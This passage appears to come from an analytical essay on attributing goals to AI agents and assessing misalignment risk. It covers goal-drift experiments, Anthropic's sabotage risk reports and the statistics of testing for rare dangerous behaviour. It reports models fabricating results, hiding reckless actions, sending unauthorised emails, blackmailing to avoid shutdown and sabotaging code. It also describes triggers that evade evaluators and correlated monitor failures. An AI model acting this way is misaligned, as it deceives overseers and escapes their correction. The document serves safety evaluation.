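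Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. The same study describes earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines persistence in an agentic task that leads to a donation, which is closer to working for an outcome than choosing a letter is. It reports that models' persistence depended on who would receive the money.

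### Assigned goals over long runs

Developers usually give an agent its goal in a system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's messages. The simplest attribution is that the agent wants to achieve that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested how long this remains true. They explicitly adopted Dennett's intentional stance.

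Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it owned. It then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no order to change. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal. A fall from 80% without pressure to 60% with it gave a score of 0.2.

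Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 simulated quarters when given a plain instruction to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given a plain instruction to minimise emissions. Drift from the assigned goal fell significantly when the prompt added that it was the agent's one and only goal. An evaluator who knew the assigned goal but not the exact wording of the prompt would therefore have predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

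Some agents also had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 such runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. To find out why, the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless text. Agents did worse afterwards when there was more of this text, but a single filler message of the same length had much less effect. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern in their own record, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

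Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Under a strongly worded prompt, all stayed at or near zero drift for 30 quarters. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the experiments.

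Another experiment compared attributing a goal based on an agent's past behaviour with attributing one based on its current instructions. The agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then edited its system prompt to say that the goal was to minimise emissions. An observer who relied on past behaviour would expect the agent to keep pursuing profit, while one who relied on the current instructions would expect it to switch. Past behaviour was the better predictor for Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, while the instructions were better for the GPT and Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning.

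A separate test of obedience to the system prompt didn't predict which models would drift from their assigned goal. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often. Yet Qwen was among the models most prone to drift, and some models that usually obeyed the user drifted less. "Follows its assigned goal" therefore seems too broad a description to predict behaviour in both settings. Ten runs in each setting are enough to show only large differences between models.

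### Comparing the accounts on the same choices

None of these experiments compares all four accounts on the same new choices. None scores people or language models on how well they predict a system's next choices from an attributed goal, compared with forecasters given a different attribution. Menon and colleagues changed the instructions in a way that distinguishes two attributions, but nobody made forecasts from them. Abels and colleagues do score predictions in a new setting. On new scenarios within each game, they also compare predictions from the weights fitted to a model's choices with predictions from the weights its persona was meant to have. But all these predictions use the same family of utility functions, and none comes from a coalition account.

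The coding agent suggests what a direct test could look like. An evaluator could divide forecasters into five groups and tell each group something different about the agent:

- its single best-fitting ranking and how often it departs from it
- the three rankings and their weights
- the ranking for each context
- that it wants to please the user
- only a list of its past choices.

Before anyone ran the trials, every forecaster would give a probability for each choice the agent might face during the night-time outage. The evaluator would then compare the groups' average losses.

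The group with only the list is essential because forecasters already know a good deal about software and AI systems. If this group predicts the agent's behaviour as well as forecasters who are also given an attributed goal, the goal has not improved the predictions. Prior knowledge is a bigger problem if the forecaster is a language model with similar training to the agent, since it might predict the agent's choice correctly simply because it would make the same one.

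## Which attributions support claims about alignment

A developer who wants to release an AI system needs to know more than what it usually does, because an attribution can predict almost every choice and still miss the one that causes a disaster. Many alignment claims are also negative, so to defend them the developer has to show that the system has no dangerous objective in any situation it is likely to meet, including situations nobody has tested.

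### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic makes claims of this kind about its own models in a series of risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 might, on its own initiative, tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic distinguished two ways in which the model could have a dangerous goal:

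- A model has **dangerous coherent misaligned goals** if goals that could lead to potentially catastrophic sabotage might motivate it "consistently, across a wide range of interactions in ordinary deployment".
- A model has **dangerous context-dependent misalignment** if it takes on a dangerous goal "in a narrow, limited subset of interactions" and does nothing elsewhere to further or hide that goal.

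Suppose the coding agent has the goal of keeping its access to a company's servers. If the goal is coherent, the agent will favour whichever response preserves its access, whether it faces a deadline, an unfamiliar system or an audit. If the goal is context-dependent, the agent might resist losing access during a night-time outage but give it up without resistance the next morning.

Anthropic offered several kinds of evidence that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goals. People had used earlier Claude models widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, without reporting the warning signs that these goals would probably produce. Anthropic also argued that its training gave the model little incentive to acquire such goals. It showed Claude Opus 4.5 the code for each of its reinforcement learning environments, or training tasks, and asked it to score from 0 to 100 how likely the environment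 was to encourage power-seeking or large-scale influence on the world. Apart from a few environments where the scoring program failed to run, none scored above 18.

This is the kind of evidence the shard account requires, because it connects a model's goals to what training rewarded. It is fairly weak, though, because the grader was the immediate predecessor of the model under study, and Anthropic admits that it has no precise definition of a "narrow" environment to check the scores against.

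Anthropic's researchers had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose, but small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent misalignment. One of the resulting models misbehaved in some settings but not others, and Anthropic thought it had a general propensity to misbehave rather than a coherent goal. These results are somewhat reassuring about coherent misaligned goals, but they also suggest that inconsistent misbehaviour is easier to produce by accident.

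Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios, examined its internal activity and monitored its early use. The problems it found were mostly overeagerness and aggressive pursuit of strongly worded instructions. In rare cases, for example, the model sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Anthropic wrote that the pattern was "well explained by the simple goal of completing assigned tasks".

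It concluded that dangerous coherent goals were very unlikely. It called its case against dangerous context-dependent misalignment "somewhat weaker" because that case depended more on exactly which scenarios had been tested. It identified no way to rule out new forms of this misalignment in other scenarios, and the rest of the analysis assumed that rare forms might exist.

### From goals to computations

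The wording of these claims has changed with each model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented a trial version of the argument. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2 in August.

| Date and main model | Claim about goals or misalignment | Overall risk |
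|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 | "Moderately confident" that it has no "consistent, coherent dangerous goals" | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low chance of dangerous coherent misaligned goals; weaker case against context-dependent misalignment | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | No significant coherent misaligned goals | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
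| August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely; low expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low |

The April definitions combine several of the accounts of inconsistent choice. Anthropic calls an assistant coherently misaligned if it is "well described" as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent. It calls misalignment context-dependent if the assistant is better described as several sub-agents that appear under different conditions, at least one of which is misaligned. The phrase "well described" fits Dennett's view, the sub-agents come from the coalition account, and the conditions come from the context-indexed account. This lets Anthropic ask how widespread misalignment is without first settling how the network produces it.

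Anthropic treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum. It suggests the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation as a rough measure of coherence. This share could be a poor guide to danger because it gives a request for a limerick the same weight as a request to rewrite a bank's security software.

The August definitions apply to computations rather than agents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic as defining misalignment as a "latent property" of a particular computation that a model carries out in a particular context. The computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's principles for the model.

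Anthropic now also distinguishes the coherence of misaligned behaviour, meaning whether it serves some goal, from its pervasiveness, meaning how many inputs trigger it. The February definitions combined the two. If a coding agent schemed skilfully to keep its access, but only during outages, its misalignment would be coherent but not pervasive. If it instead deleted files in every kind of task, the misalignment would be pervasive but might serve no goal. Separating them is an improvement because an evaluator needs different evidence for each.

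Anthropic's claim about context-dependent misalignment has become harder to interpret. In February, it argued that dangerous forms were not common, if they existed at all. In August, it argued that the expected harm from unknown severe forms was low. That could be because such misalignment is improbable or because its likely effects are small, so the August claim alone doesn't imply that it is rare. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

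Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* for February 2026 also rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", so the "low" rating in August was an increase. The system card for Mythos 5 still rated the risk very low in June, after Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had called it low. The ratings take safeguards into account as well as goals, so the increase doesn't mean that Anthropic found a dangerous goal. In the reasoning that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

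METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, has reviewed some of these arguments. For the 2025 pilot, its reviewers saw evidence that Anthropic did not publish. According to Bowman and colleagues, the reviewers endorsed the estimated level of risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence behind it. Their endorsement therefore doesn't show that they accepted the arguments about goals.

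METR had less access for its review of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version, and they describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions through the publication process. A review of this kind can test whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but not whether Anthropic described that evidence correctly.

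### What a single utility function can hide

Suppose the coding agent gains a harmful option, such as copying a customer's passwords to get past a locked system. The agent ranks this option last in 999 out of 1,000 sessions and first in the remaining one.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the agent's choices between the harmful option and asking the user would give odds of 999 to 1 in favour of asking, a utility gap of ln 999, or about 6.9. A developer could fairly report that the agent strongly prefers to ask. But the model treats the one harmful choice in a thousand as a slip, unrelated to anything else the agent does in that session.

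Whether an agent's slips are independent matters if serious harm requires several harmful choices in a row. With three such choices, each with a probability of 0.001, the probability of serious harm is one in a billion if the slips are independent, but one in a thousand if one ranking governs the whole session. Both models fit the agent's individual choices equally well.

The usual measures of fit would not reveal a dangerous ranking that produced only 0.1% of a system's answers. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure collects 179,300 answers, so such a ranking would account for about 179 of them, scattered thinly across the pairs. These would hardly ever change the majority answer for a pair, so utility model accuracy would stay almost the same. A fitted utility function can support a claim about what a system usually prefers, but not a claim that it never prefers the opposite.

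### How many clean tests are enough

A mixture of orderings makes the rare ranking explicit by giving it a weight w. If each interaction draws a ranking independently, the chance that the dangerous one appears at least once in n interactions is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ.

With w = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A component that an evaluator would probably miss in a hundred tests is therefore more likely than not to appear at least once in a thousand interactions.

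The same formula shows how many tests it takes to put an upper bound on w. If a component has weight w, all n tests will miss it with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. To rule out that weight with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough clean tests to bring this probability down to 5%.

| Weight of the dangerous component | Chance it appears in 1,000 interactions | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
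| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 99.996% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

For small weights the number of tests is close to 3/w, so limiting a component to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

"95% confidence" means that the tests would miss a component with a weight of 0.1% or more at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the system is safe, which also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. If she thought there was a 10% chance of a dangerous component with a weight of exactly 0.1%, then 3,000 clean tests should lower her estimate to about 0.5%. Anthropic's arguments about training and earlier models can help her set the initial estimate.

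Even a strict limit may be too loose for a popular product. In a million interactions, a component with a weight of 0.1% would be active about a thousand times. To be 95% confident that the component had at most a 5% chance of appearing even once in those million interactions, the evaluator would need about 58 million tests in which it never appeared, which is too many to write and read by hand.

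The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognises the dangerous ranking whenever it is active. Most tasks offer no opportunity to do serious harm, so a dangerous ranking and a harmless one will often lead to the same choice. If only one test in ten would reveal the dangerous ranking when it is active, she needs about 30,000 tests instead of 3,000.

Repeating prompts can also make testing look more thorough than it is. Suppose the evaluator runs each of 100 prompts 30 times and the dangerous ranking never appears. She has 3,000 independent tests if the ranking is set by chance on each run, but only 100 if it depends on the prompt's content. In that case, she can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such prompts bring out the dangerous ranking.

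### Contexts outside the tests

Suppose the coding agent ranks the harmful option first during every night-time outage and last at all other times. If outages make up 0.1% of its work, the chance of harm in 1,000 interactions drawn at random is again 63%. In use, this agent causes harm as often as one that picks a dangerous ranking at random. But if the evaluator never simulates an outage, the agent will pass 3,000 tests or any larger number. An evaluator who thought there was a 10% chance that outages bring out a dangerous goal should therefore still think so after the tests.

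The overall rate of harm is

p(tested) × r(tested) + p(untested) × r(untested),

where p is the share of the agent's work in each group of contexts and r is how often it does harm there. Clean tests limit only r(tested), so r(untested) could be anything from 0 to 1. If the evaluator knows that untested contexts make up no more than 0.1% of the work, she can still limit the overall rate. But that is little comfort if the untested contexts are the ones in which the agent controls something important.

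One remedy is to draw the tests at random from the system's real work. Of 3,000 such tests, about three would fall during an outage, and there would be a 5% chance that none did, as with the lottery. Anthropic partly follows this reasoning. It thinks its deliberate alignment tests provide less evidence about narrow misalignment than about coherent misalignment, so for the narrow kind it relies relatively more on monitoring the model's use inside the company.

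However, early use shows only how a system behaves in early contexts. When deadlines became more common for the coding agent, its old choice rates no longer predicted its choices, even though its rankings had not changed. Similarly, a model that behaves well while Anthropic's engineers use it to write code may face new situations when a hospital or a government adopts it.

Developers could also try to show that good behaviour carries over to untested contexts. Anthropic believes that its attempt to give Opus 4.6 a human-like persona with good values "largely succeeded". On the persona selection model, that would also be evidence about new situations, because the same character would be responding. This evidence is only as strong as the theory, and it doesn't apply in contexts that bring out a different persona.

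The trigger may also be something that no evaluator would think of. Qureshi's write-up of an interview about research on hidden behaviour in language models gives an example in which the trigger was a mention of the sea. A model with such a trigger can pass standard safety tests because nobody knows to include the trigger in them. Evaluators also can't assume that they have already listed every important context. A year after reporting that models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described four more kinds of failure in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such cases show that a context can bring out bad behaviour, but because researchers choose them for that reason, they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

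The most serious objection to relying on the distinction comes from thezvi, who doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind and suspects that it could be worse. The trigger might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a lot. Anthropic expects narrow triggers to coincide only rarely with good opportunities for harm, although it accepts that the two may be correlated. This expectation is reasonable for a trigger unrelated to power, such as a mention of the sea, but it doesn't apply when the opportunity is itself the trigger. An evaluator can't distinguish these two kinds of trigger with tests that offer no real opportunity.

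### How far an attributed goal reaches

Anthropic took the intentional stance when it explained Opus 4.6's misconduct by attributing to the model the goal of completing assigned tasks. This simple goal accounts for unauthorised emails and the aggressive collection of login credentials. It also implies that the model has no aims of its own for the world, which is why Anthropic found the pattern reassuring.

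The attribution fits some of Anthropic's own evidence less well. On difficult tasks, Opus 4.6 sometimes made up results when a software tool failed, which made the task look complete without completing it. Early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to hide this. According to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's (2026) account of the August report, Mythos 5 similarly acted in ways that could mislead users or evaluators about the quality and completeness of its work. The incidents ITmedia describes took place under controlled and deliberately extreme conditions, so they are poor evidence of how often this behaviour occurs, but they can still help show which goal fits the behaviour.

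An evaluator could therefore attribute to these systems the goal of appearing successful instead. When users' judgements and test results are accurate, the best way to appear successful is to succeed, so both goals predict the same behaviour. The predictions differ when the check is faulty. Suppose the coding agent's program passes every test by accident, and only the agent has noticed that the program will corrupt the customer's data. The goal of completing the task predicts that the agent will fix or report the fault, whereas the goal of appearing successful predicts that it will stop and announce that it has finished.

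A third explanation is that the agent invents results out of habit, without pursuing a goal. Training may have rewarded confident-looking results after a tool failed, leaving a habit like the learned response to the name Alice. The evaluator could test for this by making the invented results useless, for example by telling the agent that someone will rerun the tool and compare the outputs. If the agent still invented results, that would suggest a habit, because an agent that wanted to look successful should change its approach.

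These explanations have different consequences for safety. Suppose a developer uses the agent to test whether a new safeguard works. If the agent's objective is only to appear successful, it may report convincingly that the safeguard works when it doesn't, and the developer would then trust the safeguard too much. This is one of the outcomes Anthropic fears from a model with coherent dangerous goals, although this agent has no plan to exploit the weakness.

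Even if task completion is the right attribution, the risk depends on the task. When Andon Labs told models to maximise profits in a simulated business, an early version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than two earlier Claude models. Anthropic notes that the situation isn't directly relevant to the catastrophes it is assessing. The result still illustrates that wanting only to complete a task doesn't limit what a system will do. The attribution describes a pattern of behaviour on the tasks people have set so far, and it supports an alignment claim about other tasks only if the evaluator has reason to think the pattern continues.

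### Whether incoherence is reassuring

A system that rarely has a bad goal may be unable to carry out a long plan. Suppose the plan needs a harmful step in each of ten particular sessions. Even if the bad goal is active in half of all sessions, independently, the chance that it is active in all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent over longer runs, which gives this argument some empirical support, though they measured errors on ordinary tasks.

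Anthropic argues that coherence makes misalignment more severe. A coherently misaligned model is more likely to act on its best opportunities, because it is misaligned whenever they arise. It can also take a small step in one session to prepare for a larger one later. Models that are only occasionally misaligned might be able to supervise one another. If two such models each fail independently in 0.1% of cases, both will fail in one case in a million.

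The calculations depend heavily on independence. Two copies of the same model may share a trigger. The supervisor would then fail exactly when the model it supervises does, and the combined failure rate would be 0.1% rather than one in a million. The ten-step plan is also much easier to complete if the system can retry a step. If completed steps are never undone, a system that pursues the goal in half its sessions will finish ten steps in 20 sessions on average. One that pursues it in 0.1% of sessions would need 10,000, which a widely used coding agent might run through in a day. The system wouldn't have to remember the plan if it could tell from the files which step came next.

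Anthropic mentions two other ways narrow misalignment could have lasting effects. The same trigger might recur in many similar situations, or the misaligned behaviour might influence the model's later inputs. For instance, a coding agent might leave an instruction in a shared file during an outage and then follow it the next day as if a colleague had written it.

Other harms don't need a sustained goal. A single command can delete a database or publish a secret, and a system can issue it by mistake or because of a brief change in how it ranks its options. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that coherent misaligned goals "are not a strict prerequisite for all forms of sabotage", and its description of the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By April, Anthropic had excluded "honest mistakes". The narrower scope makes the argument about goals easier to follow, but even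 if a developer establishes that a model has no dangerous goals, the model may still be unsafe.

Unintended harm is also central to thezvi's criticism. He argues that a threat model focused on intentional harm misses the kind of failure that occurred before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. He accepts that the attack itself could be called intentional harm, but thinks most of the harm was incidental, including damage to the training pipeline. If he is right, agents can do serious damage without intending to.

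After thorough testing, any dangerous goals still undiscovered are more likely to be narrow ones, for which the evidence is weakest, unless the model can hide a pervasive goal. A dangerous goal that is active and visible in half of all interactions has a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once in ten tests, while one that appears in 0.1% of interactions will probably go undetected through hundreds. Anthropic notes that coherence makes misalignment both more severe and easier to find, and accepts this trade-off.

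An AI system's inconsistency protects against some harms more than others. It gives real protection against a plan whose steps all require the same goal and can each be tried only once. It gives much less if the steps can be retried, and almost none against a single irreversible act. An evaluator who claims that a system is too inconsistent to be dangerous should therefore say which harms she means and why she expects the system's lapses to be independent of one another.

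She also needs to know how widely people will use the system. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who leads clients up more dangerous climbs than a novice would. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as its predecessor but performs ten times as many tasks, it will misbehave five times as often overall. Those tasks may also give it more power to do harm.
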